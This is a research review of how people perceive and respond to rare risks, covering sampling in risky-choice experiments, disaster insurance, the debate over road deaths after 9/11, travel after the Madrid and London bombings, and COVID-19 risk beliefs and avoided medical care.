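Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. A doctor may know the same figure but have vaccinated many children without ever seeing a seizure. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives this as an example of how two people with equivalent information might reach different decisions.

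One experiment tested the idea on 100 students in Israel. Half the students read descriptions of pairs of gambles, as in most earlier research. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons, one for each gamble. Pressing a button showed one random outcome, and students could press as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money. In one problem, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was chosen by 36% of the students who read the odds and 72% of those who used the buttons.

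Across six problems, the share of students choosing the option with the better expected value differed between the two groups by an average of 36 percentage points. All six differences were in the direction expected if people who sampled gave the rare outcome less weight, and five were statistically significant.

Most students had not sampled enough. The median student drew 15 outcomes per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate why with 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which one outcome has a 10% chance. Of these people, 392 will see that outcome once or never, and only 323 will see it more than twice. The average is still two because a few people see it very often.

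In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 students saw the loss less often than expected, and all 12 gambled. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, 6 gambled, close to the share among students who had read the odds. The groups are tiny, and some of the 13 saw more losses than expected, but the results suggest that much of the gap comes from what people happened to see. Someone who has never seen a loss may not know it exists, so their choice to gamble doesn't show that they underweight it.

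Recent draws also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is less likely to have happened recently, so people can give it too little weight even if it came up in their sample as often as its true probability would predict.

*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) attributes the sampling-error explanation to Fox and Hadar, but argues that people underweight rare events even after accounting for small samples. The largest review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig), supports both claims to some extent. It analyzed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that a gap remained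 when sampling error was almost absent. The size of the remaining gap depended on the type of problem, and the review found signs that people weighted probabilities differently in the two modes when choosing between a risky option and a safe one.

Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, suggest that part of the gap reflects how confident people are about the odds. Someone who reads that the chance of a loss is 10% knows the true odds, while someone who has seen one loss in ten draws has only a rough estimate. It may be reasonable for them to choose differently.

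In the 2004 experiment, "rare" meant a probability of 20% or less, and the lowest probability was 2.5%. The dangers that most concern regulators are much rarer, so small samples matter much more for them. If an activity has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a person each time, 99% of people could do it 1,000 times without harm, and from personal experience they would conclude that it was perfectly safe.

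### Insurance against disasters

Insurance is a good test outside the laboratory, because people pay for it with their own money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that behavioral economists widely accept that people buy too little cover against unlikely catastrophes. People who overweighted every small risk would be keen to buy such cover. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the subject, but the observation rests on decades of research into floods and earthquakes.

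People who go without disaster insurance may have considered the danger but expect the government to help afterward, as Trout points out, or think their own house is safer than their neighbors'. In a 2009 laboratory experiment that held the expected loss and the insurer's markup constant, Susan Laury and colleagues found that people bought more insurance against less likely losses. The researchers concluded that something other than low probability must explain why people go without disaster insurance.

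Averages also don't show how differently people respond. Sunstein cites experiments by Gary McClelland and colleagues in which people facing unlikely losses fell into two groups. One group would pay little or nothing for insurance, and the other would pay far more than the expected loss. If half of the people pay nothing and the other half pay ten times the expected loss, the average payment is five times the expected loss, although nobody pays that amount.

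One explanation is that people sort small risks into rough categories, such as "it certainly won't happen" and "it may happen". They ignore risks in the first category, and the exact size of a risk in the second matters little to them. This would explain why, in a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues that Sunstein describes, people offered about the same average premium to insure against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million, even though a fair premium for the first would be 100 times too high for the last.

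The way a danger is presented can affect whether people ignore it or guard against it. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, the same risk adds up to about 1%, which may sound worth guarding against. A vivid description can have a similar effect. Sunstein reports that people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, even though the latter also covers terrorism.

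Worry seems to lower the threshold at which people take a very small risk seriously, according to research that Trout reviews. Recent events also affect whether people buy insurance. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 74% chance of staying dry for 30 years, so most owners could conclude from experience that insurance is a waste of money. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply, then falls steadily as memories fade. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein sees this effect as useful because reminding people of real disasters makes them more likely to protect themselves.

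## Driving instead of flying after September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States and killed about 3,000 people. Many Americans then avoided flying, and some of them drove instead, which is much more dangerous over the same distance. Gigerenzer estimates that this switch to driving killed about 1,600 people over the next year, six times the 256 passengers who died on the four planes. The case is a common example of how avoiding a dread risk, an unlikely event that kills many people at once, can expose people to a greater danger.

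To judge the precaution, the extra road deaths should be compared with the lives that people saved by staying off planes. Comparing them with the deaths of the 256 passengers is the wrong test, because those passengers were already dead when other people decided to drive. No second attack like the first one followed, so staying off planes probably saved very few lives. If the estimate of road deaths is even roughly right, the precaution did net harm. It is harder to establish how many extra people died on the roads and whether fear of flying was the reason.

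### Less flying, more driving, more crashes

Gigerenzer argues that Americans flew less and drove more after the attacks, and that more of them died in road crashes as a result. The drop in flying is well established. Passengers flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than in October 2000, and the year-on-year declines in November and December were 17% and 12%.

The second link is harder to establish because nobody records how many people give up a flight and drive. Gigerenzer looked for indirect signs in the government's traffic estimates, particularly for rural interstate highways, where people do much of their long-distance driving. These are the changes in miles driven compared with a year earlier:

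| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

The jump on rural interstates is what one would expect if people were driving instead of flying. Each figure is a change from the year before, so rural interstate traffic in the last period was only 0.2% below a level that had itself risen by more than 4%. If the extra drivers had gone back to flying, it should have fallen much further. The last row therefore does not support Gigerenzer's conclusion that traffic returned to normal after a year.

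For the third link, Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes with the monthly averages for 1996 to 2000. The count for each month had been stable from year to year, averaging about 2,500 in February and 3,500 in August, and the largest deviations in those five years averaged about 115 crashes. From January to August 2001, there were nine more fatal crashes a month than the five-year average. From October 2001 to September 2002, every month was above average, and most exceeded the highest figure for that month in the previous five years.

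To estimate the death toll, Gigerenzer added nine crashes a month to the five-year average for fatal crashes and subtracted the result from the actual number. That left 317 extra fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 and 1,188 in the next nine months, or 1,505 in total. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, this corresponds to 1,595 deaths.

The three links are not fully consistent. An extra 1,505 crashes a year is about 125 a month, or roughly 4% of the usual number, but driving grew only about two percentage points faster than it had before the attacks. The extra miles explain only about half of the extra crashes unless they were about twice as dangerous as ordinary miles. The timing is also odd, because the surplus of crashes was largest in January and March 2002, although air travel had been recovering since October.

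### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have produced very different totals. Gigerenzer's first estimate, published in 2004 and described in Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, covered only the last three months of 2001. Sivak and Flannagan (2004) re-examined the same three months in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) used a statistical model to cover a longer period.

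| Estimate | Period | Extra deaths | Basis for the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer's first estimate | October–December 2001 | 353 | Average for 1996–2000 |
| Sivak and Flannagan | October–December 2001 | 1,018 | Trend from 2000 to 2001 in January–August |
| Gigerenzer | October 2001–September 2002 | 1,595 | Average for 1996–2000, plus nine crashes a month |
| Blalock and colleagues | Late 2001 | 327 a month | Model with time trends, weather and road conditions |
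| Blalock and colleagues | Late 2001 onward, with a weakening effect | Up to 2,300 | The same model |

The first two rows cover the same months, so the gap of 665 deaths comes from how many deaths each analysis expected without the attacks. Gigerenzer's crash figures imply that roughly 9,500 people die on American roads in an ordinary three-month period. Lowering the expected number by about 7% therefore almost triples the estimate of additional deaths. Neither baseline is clearly right, because a five-year average can miss a recent trend and a trend measured over eight months may be partly chance.

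Blalock and colleagues' figure of 327 deaths a month comes to 981 over three months, close to Sivak and Flannagan's total. But Blalock and colleagues' results changed as they revised the work. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005) gives 1,200 deaths in the months after the attacks. Another version of the work gives 344 deaths a month in late 2001 and about 2,170 in total. The estimates for late 2001 are fairly consistent, but the total also depends on how quickly the effect faded.

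According to The Cornell Daily Sun, the researchers compared deaths involving commercial vehicles with other road deaths, and only the other road deaths increased. Truck drivers use the same roads in the same weather, but fear of flying doesn't lead them to drive more. Bad weather or road conditions are therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

Even so, Blalock and colleagues calculated that the growth in miles driven accounted for only about 185 of the 327 deaths a month, or 56%. Gigerenzer's figures imply a similar share, roughly half. Something other than the amount of driving seems to have contributed to the rest.

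### The case against the switch from planes to cars

The strongest challenge came in 2009 from Su, Rothman and colleagues at the University of Minnesota, who noted that Gigerenzer had not tested whether the changes were statistically significant. They ran the tests and confirmed that Americans flew less in the last three months of 2001, but found no significant nationwide increase in driving or road deaths. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) explains the dispute in detail.

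Their main argument was that traffic growth of 2.8% or 2.9% after the attacks was ordinary. From 1970 to 2004, Americans drove on average 2.91% more in a given month than in the same month a year earlier. Gigerenzer's case depends on treating the 0.9% growth of early 2001 as normal instead. Growth of 5.2% on rural interstates looks high compared with either figure, but the long-run average covers all roads and may not be the right comparison for rural interstates.

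When Su's team divided the country into three regions, they found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where most of the victims had died, even though driving there had not increased significantly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* reports that fatal crashes involving drugs or alcohol also rose steeply in the region. Su's team concluded that stress from the attacks had made people drive worse.

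If that is right, fear still caused deaths, but not by leading people to take a bad precaution. Someone who crashes on their daily drive to work because they are distracted or drunk was not trying to avoid a danger, so telling them that flying is safer than driving would not have saved them.

Sivak and Flannagan also found that most of the extra deaths occurred on local roads, and that pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share. People who drive across several states also use local roads at each end of the trip, and they may hit pedestrians. But if replacing flights with long drives were the whole explanation, one would expect more of the deaths on highways.

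Another objection is that national totals can't show whether the people who died on the roads were the people who had stopped flying, even if flying fell and road deaths rose in the same months. Kuss, in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, warns of the ecological fallacy, the error of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups, and argues that researchers would have to analyze the individual deaths. According to Ayton and colleagues, the psychologist Jonathan Baron found in 2004 that fatal crashes rose more among out-of-state drivers than among drivers in their home states. This supports the idea that people replaced flights with long drives, though it doesn't show that any particular driver had considered flying.

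*Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11* (Deonandan and Backwell, 2011) compared the 20 days after the attacks with the same days in 2000 and 2002. It found no appreciable change in the fatality rate, although there were more minor injuries than in 2000. This is only weak evidence against Gigerenzer, because the period is short and many people may have canceled their trips altogether.

### The state-by-state reply

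Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer responded to Su's team in 2012 with a state-by-state analysis that included Washington, D.C. As Ayton and colleagues report, monthly driving per inhabitant averaged 27.2 miles more in the last three months of 2001 than a year earlier. The usual increase for those months in the previous five years was 9.9 miles. Before September, the increases in 2001 had been no larger than usual.

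They also pointed out that the earlier test of national driving used only nine monthly totals, three from each of three years. With so few figures, the test had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the data. The lack of a significant result is therefore poor evidence that driving did not increase.

The geographical pattern also supports Gigerenzer's explanation. Driving increased most in states with many miles of highway or many cars per inhabitant, and somewhat more in states closer to New York. Deaths rose more in states where driving rose more, but they did not rise more in states closer to New York, and several Midwestern states had substantial increases. This pattern is hard to explain by stress concentrated in the Northeast.

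This makes it likely that Americans drove more than usual and that some of them died as a result. It gives less support to any particular death toll. The figure of 27.2 miles is an average across states that counts Wyoming as much as California, so it can't simply be multiplied by the national population. The correlation between changes in driving and changes in deaths was 0.42, so driving accounts for about 18% of the variation between states.

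The reply also left open the possibility that stress contributed to the extra deaths. Deaths per mile driven rose by an average of 4.2% in the last three months of 2001, and 10.7% in the Northeast. Newer evidence makes such an effect more plausible. Harvard Medical School describes a study in *JAMA Psychiatry* in which US traffic deaths rose by 14.3%, or nearly 20 deaths, on the day after mass shootings, but did not rise after shootings in which nobody died. A one-day increase is weak evidence about a surplus that lasted a year, but it suggests that distressing news can make roads more dangerous for people who have not changed their travel plans.

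Both explanations are probably partly true. If extra driving caused about half of the extra deaths, it killed about 800 people by Gigerenzer's total and about 1,150 by Blalock and colleagues' upper figure, both well above 256. Half of the lowest estimate for late 2001 is fewer than 180 deaths, but that estimate covers only three months.

### Madrid and London

After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, Spaniards drove less. In *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, López-Rousseau (2005) found that long-distance train travel fell by about 4% in March and 6% in April, but that no extra road deaths followed. The bombers had attacked short-distance trains, and passengers did not fully return to those until September, according to Thomas Baumert's chapter in *Estimating behavioral changes for transportation modes after terrorist attacks* (von Winterfeldt and Prager, 2010). They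 don't seem to have switched to the metro or buses in large numbers either. Metro use fell by 21% on the day of the attack and bus use by 8%, and both rebounded the next day, when huge crowds traveled to a demonstration. Baumert suggests that people who avoided the trains mostly made fewer trips.

People who avoid trains are much safer staying at home than driving. Spain had fewer cars per person than the United States and good public transport, so its people had less need or opportunity to drive. López-Rousseau also suggested that decades of terrorism had made Spaniards less alarmed by a new attack. But no one measured their alarm, and the fall in train travel is evidence that they felt some.

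On July 7, 2005, bombers killed 52 people on three Underground trains and a bus in London. Ayton and colleagues used figures from other years to predict travel and casualties in each part of the year, then compared the predictions with the actual numbers. Over the nine four-week periods after the attacks, Londoners made 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than predicted, while the number of cyclists on the main roads was 10.6% higher than predicted. In the second half of 2005, 1,604 cyclists were injured or killed, 214 more than predicted. Car casualties did not show a similar rise; there were 7,502, compared with a predicted 7,674.

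Few people could easily switch to driving in central London. Only 11% of those who worked there commuted by car, parking was scarce, and drivers had to pay £8 to enter the area on a weekday. Cycling was easier to start but much more dangerous than taking the Underground. Ayton and colleagues cite 2004 figures of about 153 deaths per billion bicycle trips and nine per billion Underground trips, so a cyclist was about 16 times as likely to die on a trip as an Underground passenger.

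The estimate of 214 casualties is open to question. In another chapter of the report that von Winterfeldt and Prager led, Barbara Fasolo and colleagues at the London School of Economics also found more cycling but no abnormal rise in casualties. They divided the number of cyclist casualties in the second half of each year by the number in the first half. The ratio was 1.13 for 2005, within the range of 1.09 to 1.16 for the previous three years. Yet Ayton and colleagues' counts for 2005 give a ratio of 1.24, so the two teams disagree about how many casualties there were as well as how many to expect. Fasolo's team also found that cyclist deaths rose from 8 in 2004 to 21 in 2005, but the rise had started before the bombings.

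The evidence that people avoided the attacked form of transport is therefore stronger than the evidence that avoiding it harmed them. But people do not always avoid it. Researchers found no significant fall in Tokyo subway travel after a nerve gas attack on the subway killed 12 people in 1995. One likely reason is that commuters had few other ways to get to work.

### Fear, beliefs and airport queues

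None of these studies measured how likely travelers thought another attack was, so they can't show how much travelers overestimated the risk. In the London report, researchers attributed about 82% of the fall in Underground journeys to heightened perceptions of risk, but this was the share left after they had accounted for closed stations, delays and other factors. The September 11 studies measured miles traveled and deaths.

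Sivak and Flannagan estimated in 2003 that driving the length of an average nonstop flight, about 720 miles, was 65 times as risky as flying. A traveler who knew the risks of both would have had to believe that terrorism had made flying 65 times as dangerous to consider driving equally safe. Some people may have believed that, and others may not have known how dangerous driving is. Others may have known that flying was safer but been too frightened to board a plane.

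In October 2001, no one could be sure that the danger of flying was small. Ayton and colleagues point out that more attacks might have followed, and that someone tried to blow up an American airliner 14 weeks after September 11. For a few weeks, when people knew little about the hijackers' network, postponing a trip would have been a reasonable precaution. Driving across the country was harder to justify because the danger of driving was already well known.

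Some travelers may have avoided flying without being afraid of it. New security checks made flying slower and less convenient, especially for short trips, where a car was a practical alternative. Blalock's coauthor Daniel Simon told The Cornell Daily Sun that the team could not distinguish at all between fear and "the hassle of security." At the small airport in Ithaca, New York, the number of departing passengers fell by 11% in 2001, and the assistant manager blamed fear and the economy rather than the new security.

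Airport security can discourage people from flying even after their fear has faded. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an estimate that delays and added costs at airports led to 500 or more extra road deaths a year. Those deaths would be a countervailing harm of the government's precaution rather than a result of travelers' mistaken beliefs. Gigerenzer recommends telling the public that driving 12 miles is about as likely to kill them as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. That might reassure frightened travelers, but it would not reduce delays at airport security.

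## COVID-19: beliefs about the risk, and the harm from closed schools and avoided care

Beliefs about COVID-19 are much better documented than people's fear after September 11, which researchers had to infer from airline and traffic figures, because survey teams began asking people in early 2020 how likely they were to catch the virus and die of it. The disease killed more than a million Americans, most of them old, so the danger was not rare for everyone. But a child or healthy young adult who caught it was very unlikely to die, and many people greatly overestimated how common such deaths were.

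### Beliefs about who would die

In *Know your epidemic, know your response*, Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues (2020) analyzed a survey of 5,414 American adults from March 10–16, 2020, the week the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The survey asked people for the percent chance that they would die if they caught the coronavirus. The average answer was 14%, about ten times common estimates. Yet 23.6% of people put the chance at zero, and the same proportion put it at 20% or more.

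People also underestimated how steeply the danger rose with age. Abel, Byker and Carpenter (2020), in *Socially Optimal Mistakes?*, asked 928 Americans, most of them middle-aged or younger, how many of every 1,000 infected people in different age groups would die. For people under 40, the average answer was about 14, roughly seven times the figure of 2 in the Chinese data that the researchers used as a benchmark. For people over 80, the average answer was 118, below the benchmark of 148, and the median was less than half the benchmark.

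Abel and colleagues attribute the high estimates to the availability heuristic. In a second round in May, people who knew of someone who had died of COVID-19 gave estimates about twice as high as other people's. Some participants had to track a virus moving around a grid while they answered, and this distraction raised their estimates. The researchers argue that distracted people rely more on whatever comes to mind. But distraction could also make answers more random, which tends to raise the average estimate of a small number. Reminding people of a death they knew about, a more direct test of availability, had no statistically significant effect.

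Ladapo, Rothwell and Ramirez (2021), in *Association of COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions With Household Isolation in the United States*, used Gallup surveys of 24,649 adults between July and December 2020. These are the average answers to four questions:

| Question | Average answer | Benchmark | Overestimation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of COVID-19 deaths that were under 55 | 43% | 7% | 6.1 |
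| Share of hospitalized patients who were under 55 | 46% | 38% | 1.2 |
| Share of hospitalized patients who died | 25% | 12% | 2.1 |
| Share of infected people who needed a hospital | 34% | 5% or 12% | 6.8 or 2.8 |

The last row has two benchmarks because Ladapo and colleagues are inconsistent about the hospitalization rate. They describe it as about 5%, based on an estimate that allowed for unreported infections, but compare the answers with 12%. If the lower figure is right, the overestimation factor more than doubles.

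People still gave high estimates of the risk from COVID-19 after vaccines became available. Graso (2022), in *The new normal*, surveyed about 1,500 people in April 2021 and January 2022. The median estimate was that children accounted for 5% of COVID-19 deaths worldwide. Among the deaths for which UNICEF had ages, everyone under 20 accounted for about 0.4%. The median respondent also thought that a healthy person under 65 had a 5% chance of dying of the disease. Graso recruited participants through online work platforms and social media, so the exact figures may not hold for any country's population.

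*COVID-19 risk perceptions after the end of the public health emergency* (Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,000 people in Japan in August 2023, three months after the government ended the public health emergency. On average, respondents put their chance of catching the virus in the next month at 9.65%. The researchers estimate that 2.72% of the population caught it. However, 13.9% of respondents put their chance below 0.001%.

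### How the questions affected the answers

In the American survey from March 2020, the average overstates the typical person's error because some respondents put the chance of dying at 20% or more. The median estimate was only 3.8%. If common estimates of the risk were around 1.4%, the median respondent overestimated the danger by a factor of about 2.7, rather than the factor of ten implied by the average.

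In the Japanese survey, a coding decision added to this effect. The highest answer people could choose was "20% or higher", which the researchers counted as 60%, the midpoint between 20% and 100%. Only 9.4% of respondents chose it, but they contributed 5.6 points of the 9.65% average. If all of them meant exactly 20%, the average would be about 5.9%, still twice the infection rate, and the overestimation factor would fall from 3.5 to 2.2.

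Some survey scales made an accurate answer impossible. *Does higher perceived risk of morbidity and mortality decrease risk-taking?* (Boon-Falleur, Dormont and Chevallier, 2022) analyzed a French survey that asked people to estimate their chance of dying of COVID-19 but offered no number below 1%. A 30-year-old who correctly believed the chance to be one in 1,000 had to overstate it tenfold or answer "I don't know". The scale also stopped at 25%, so it could not record higher estimates.

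Answers to a question about flu are the best evidence that the format matters. In spring 2020, Attema, L'Haridon and colleagues asked French adults how many of every 100 people infected with the coronavirus died (*Beliefs and Risk Perceptions About COVID-19*, 2021). The average answer was 16. When they asked some of the same people about seasonal flu, the average was nearly 13, although flu kills fewer than one in 200 of the people it infects in France. The respondents overestimated the familiar disease by a larger factor than the new one. Fear of a new virus cannot easily explain this, but a scale without fractions and a tendency to answer towards its middle can. Most respondents correctly thought COVID-19 was deadlier than flu.

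Ladapo and colleagues' question about deaths under 55 had a similar problem. It asked people to divide deaths among six age groups, four of them below 55, so someone who knew nothing and divided the deaths evenly would have attributed 67% to people under 55. The average answer of 43% lies between this and the true 7%, as one would expect from people who knew that the old were at greater risk but were unsure how much greater.

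The benchmarks also changed. Attema and colleagues cite early reports from March 2020 that put the death rate at 3% to 4%, while seven (1%) of the 705 people who tested positive on the cruise ship Diamond Princess had died by the end of February. In French hospital data at the time of the first survey, the death rate among diagnosed patients was about 10%, because doctors were mostly testing people who were already very ill. Someone who said 10% after hearing the hospital figure was repeating a real statistic about the wrong group. According to Abel and colleagues, even the Chinese benchmark for people under 40 may have been too high, which would make their respondents' overestimate larger.

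These problems make the size of the error uncertain, but they don't explain all of it. Abel and colleagues asked for deaths per 1,000, showed respondents their own answers as percentages and let them make corrections. Chiba and colleagues offered a category below 0.001% and told people two recent infection rates, 0.83% and 2.77%, before they answered. In both surveys, people still overestimated the risk on average.

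Members of the British public interviewed for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) rarely described risk in numbers unless asked. Instead, they described the kind of person they thought was at high or low risk. The researchers also surveyed 500 people and compared each person's rating of their own risk with a rough estimate based on their age and health. People at higher risk tended to give higher ratings, but the relationship was loose, with a correlation of 0.4. The ratings can't show whether people overestimated the risk, because a scale from "not at all likely" to "almost certain" has no benchmark for accuracy.

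### Optimism and underestimation in early 2020

Before the virus spread widely in Europe, people more often underestimated the risk than overestimated it. McColl, Debin and colleagues (2021), in *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?*, surveyed volunteers from a flu-monitoring network in France, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In mid-February 2020, the median respondent put their own chance of catching the virus in the coming weeks at no more than 1%. By early April, about 5% of people in the first three countries and 15% in the United Kingdom had caught it, according to government figures cited in the paper.

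Political leaders made the same mistake. On February 26, President Trump said that the number of American cases would soon be close to zero. On March 2, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, encouraged residents to go out on the town despite the virus. Within weeks, the city's hospitals were overwhelmed. Ciancio and colleagues note that observers came to recognize that the United States had acted late. Using a model, researchers at Columbia University estimated that imposing the same restrictions a week earlier would have prevented tens of thousands of American deaths by early May. The model assumes that people would have complied equally well before the danger was visible, but even a much smaller number would mean that the country missed a serious danger in early 2020.

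People who overestimate a risk in general may still think it applies mainly to others. In McColl and colleagues' third survey, at the peak of the first wave, the median respondent put their own chance of infection at 10% to 20% but thought that more than half of the people in their country were at risk. The researchers call this gap comparative optimism, but it is not evidence that people underestimated their own risk. By then they mostly did not, and much of the gap came from very high estimates for everyone else.

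The optimists were less likely to wear masks, use hand gel or avoid people who looked sick, though they washed their hands and avoided public transportation about as much as others. Their optimism therefore doesn't seem to be a reasonable response to having taken more precautions than others. However, some of them may really have been at lower risk, for example because they lived alone or met few people.

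This optimism did not last everywhere. In Attema and colleagues' first French survey, around April 1, people put their own chance of catching the virus by the end of the epidemic at 34% and expected 45% of the population to catch it. By late April, after five weeks of lockdown, the figures were 46% for themselves and 34% for the population. Neither set of answers was clearly too high, since most of the population caught the virus in the following years, though both were far above the share of French people who had caught it at the time of the surveys.

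### Whether beliefs drove behavior

Ladapo and colleagues found that people who overestimated the danger were 5.6 to 11.8 percentage points more likely, depending on the question, to have had little or no contact with anyone outside their household in the previous day. These figures are adjusted for age, health, political party and other characteristics. Graso found that people with higher estimates of the danger were more likely to support vaccine passports, mask rules and other restrictions after vulnerable people had been vaccinated.

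These are correlations, and isolating may itself lead people to give higher estimates of the risk. Someone who stays at home for other reasons may follow the news more, or may come to believe in a danger that justifies the sacrifice. A generally anxious person may both isolate and give high estimates. Even if overestimation caused the whole difference that Ladapo and colleagues found, it would explain only a small part of the isolation, since 53% to 57% of all respondents were isolating.

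Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In the American survey from March 2020, the share of people who had canceled something or avoided others rose by about 14 percentage points with each doubling of national cases. People's estimates of their chance of catching the virus rose by 3.8 points, but their estimates of the chance of dying if infected did not rise. That suggests people stayed away from others because the virus was spreading, not because they had come to think it deadlier. But sports leagues suspended their seasons and schools began to close that same week, which could also have changed behavior.

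Experiments that change people's beliefs are better evidence, and they do not support the simple claim that exaggerated fear leads to excessive caution. In *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020) surveyed 3,610 people in the United States and Britain in late March. On average, participants thought that one infected person would infect 28 others, while experts' estimates ranged from one to six. The researchers randomly told some participants that the figure was two and others that it was five. Both numbers came from real studies, so nobody was deceived. Because the groups were assigned at random and both were made to think about infectiousness, any difference between them should come from the number itself.

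People in the group with the higher number became less willing to take precautions. For each additional person they thought a carrier would infect, they were 0.5 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid meeting people at high risk, and 0.26 points less likely to say they would wash their hands often. The researchers attribute this to fatalism. The effects are small, and they are effects on what people said they would do. They also come from beliefs about how infectious the virus is, and believing that it is deadly might have the opposite effect.

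Abel and colleagues tested whether beliefs about the virus's deadliness affected what people did. They told some participants the death rate for their own age group, which for most was much lower than they had thought. This did not change how many people watched a video about protecting themselves or donated to an emergency fund, but the share who watched a video about protecting old people fell by 9 percentage points, or 28%. When the researchers also told people how dangerous the virus was to the old, that share no longer fell, and the share who donated was almost 7 points higher than among people who received no information. The effects were again modest, partly because many participants still overestimated the risk after reading the correct figure, even though they said they believed it.

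In a 2023 experiment in Japan, Chiba and colleagues showed people four real news items, such as a doctor's warning that hospitals were close to collapse or a minister's statement that there was no new wave. None of the four had a statistically significant effect on average beliefs, although a gloomier message had clearly raised estimates in April, before the emergency ended. Three of the four items were pessimistic and none gave a figure for the risk of infection, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether accurate figures would have corrected people's beliefs.

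None of these experiments measured whether correcting a belief changed support for closing schools or businesses. But there is good evidence that people's early caution was mostly voluntary. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) used phone location data to compare businesses in neighboring areas with different rules. Customer visits fell by 60%, but legal orders explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. People were mostly responding to the virus rather than to legal orders, though someone with accurate beliefs about the risk might also have stopped going to restaurants in March 2020.

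### Low personal risk and the risk to others

A 25-year-old who stayed at home in 2020 may have been protecting a grandparent. Unlike someone who drives instead of flying, a person who avoids infection also protects everyone they would have infected, an effect economists call an externality. Deciding whether a precaution was worthwhile therefore requires counting the reduced risk to those people too.

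Abel and colleagues used benchmarks of 2 deaths per 1,000 infected people under 40 and 148 per 1,000 infected people over 80. At those rates, a precaution that prevents 1,000 infections among people under 40 saves two of their lives. If one in ten of them would have infected someone over 80, it also saves about 15 people in that age group. Most of the benefit would then go to people other than those who took the precaution.

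Abel and colleagues ask whether young people's exaggerated fears were "socially optimal mistakes". A young person who overestimates their own risk tenfold may take about the right amount of care, though for the wrong reason. But nobody needs to be misled, because people in the experiment who learned the risks to both themselves and older people did as much for older people as those who kept their mistaken beliefs, and gave more money.

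The argument is weaker if the grandparent would have caught the virus from someone else a week later, because staying at home then only delayed the infection. Delay was valuable in spring 2020, when hospitals were filling up and there was no vaccine, but much less so once old people could get vaccinated and treatments had improved. The argument also covers only precautions that reduce infections, so it doesn't support staying at home with chest pain, which protects almost nobody.

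### Avoided medical care

At the end of June 2020, 41% of American adults surveyed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said they had delayed or avoided medical care because of concerns about COVID-19, and 12% said they had avoided urgent or emergency care (Czeisler, Marynak and colleagues, 2020, *Delay or Avoidance of Medical Care Because of COVID-19–Related Concerns*).

Hartnett, Kite-Powell and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Emergency Department Visits*, counted 42% fewer visits to American emergency departments in the four weeks from March 29 than in the same period of 2019. Some of the missing visits weren't needed, because with schools closed and fewer cars on the road, children caught fewer infections from each other and fewer people had accidents. But Lange, Ritchey and colleagues at the CDC found that in the ten weeks after the national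 emergency began, visits also fell by 23% for heart attacks and 20% for strokes. No order prevented people with these conditions from going to a hospital, so fear of infection is a likely cause, along with reluctance to burden doctors and official messages to stay at home.

Cancer screening fell mainly because it was less available, rather than because people feared the virus. Chen, Haynes and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Cancer Screening Deficit in the United States With the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that breast cancer screening was 91% lower in April 2020 than a year earlier, and colorectal screening 79% lower. Federal officials had recommended in March that hospitals postpone non-essential procedures, and many clinics stopped offering routine screening, so even women who did not fear the virus often could not get a mammogram. By July, monthly breast screening had almost returned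 to normal, but this did not make up for the tests people had missed.

The number of people who died because they avoided care is much harder to estimate. In *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on cancer deaths due to delays in diagnosis*, Maringe, Spicer and colleagues (2020) projected that if a year of disruption delayed diagnoses in England, between 3,291 and 3,621 more people would die of breast, colorectal, lung and esophageal cancer within five years. This is a projection rather than a count, and it includes the effects of suspended services as well as patients' reluctance to see a doctor, so it doesn't show how many people died because of fear.

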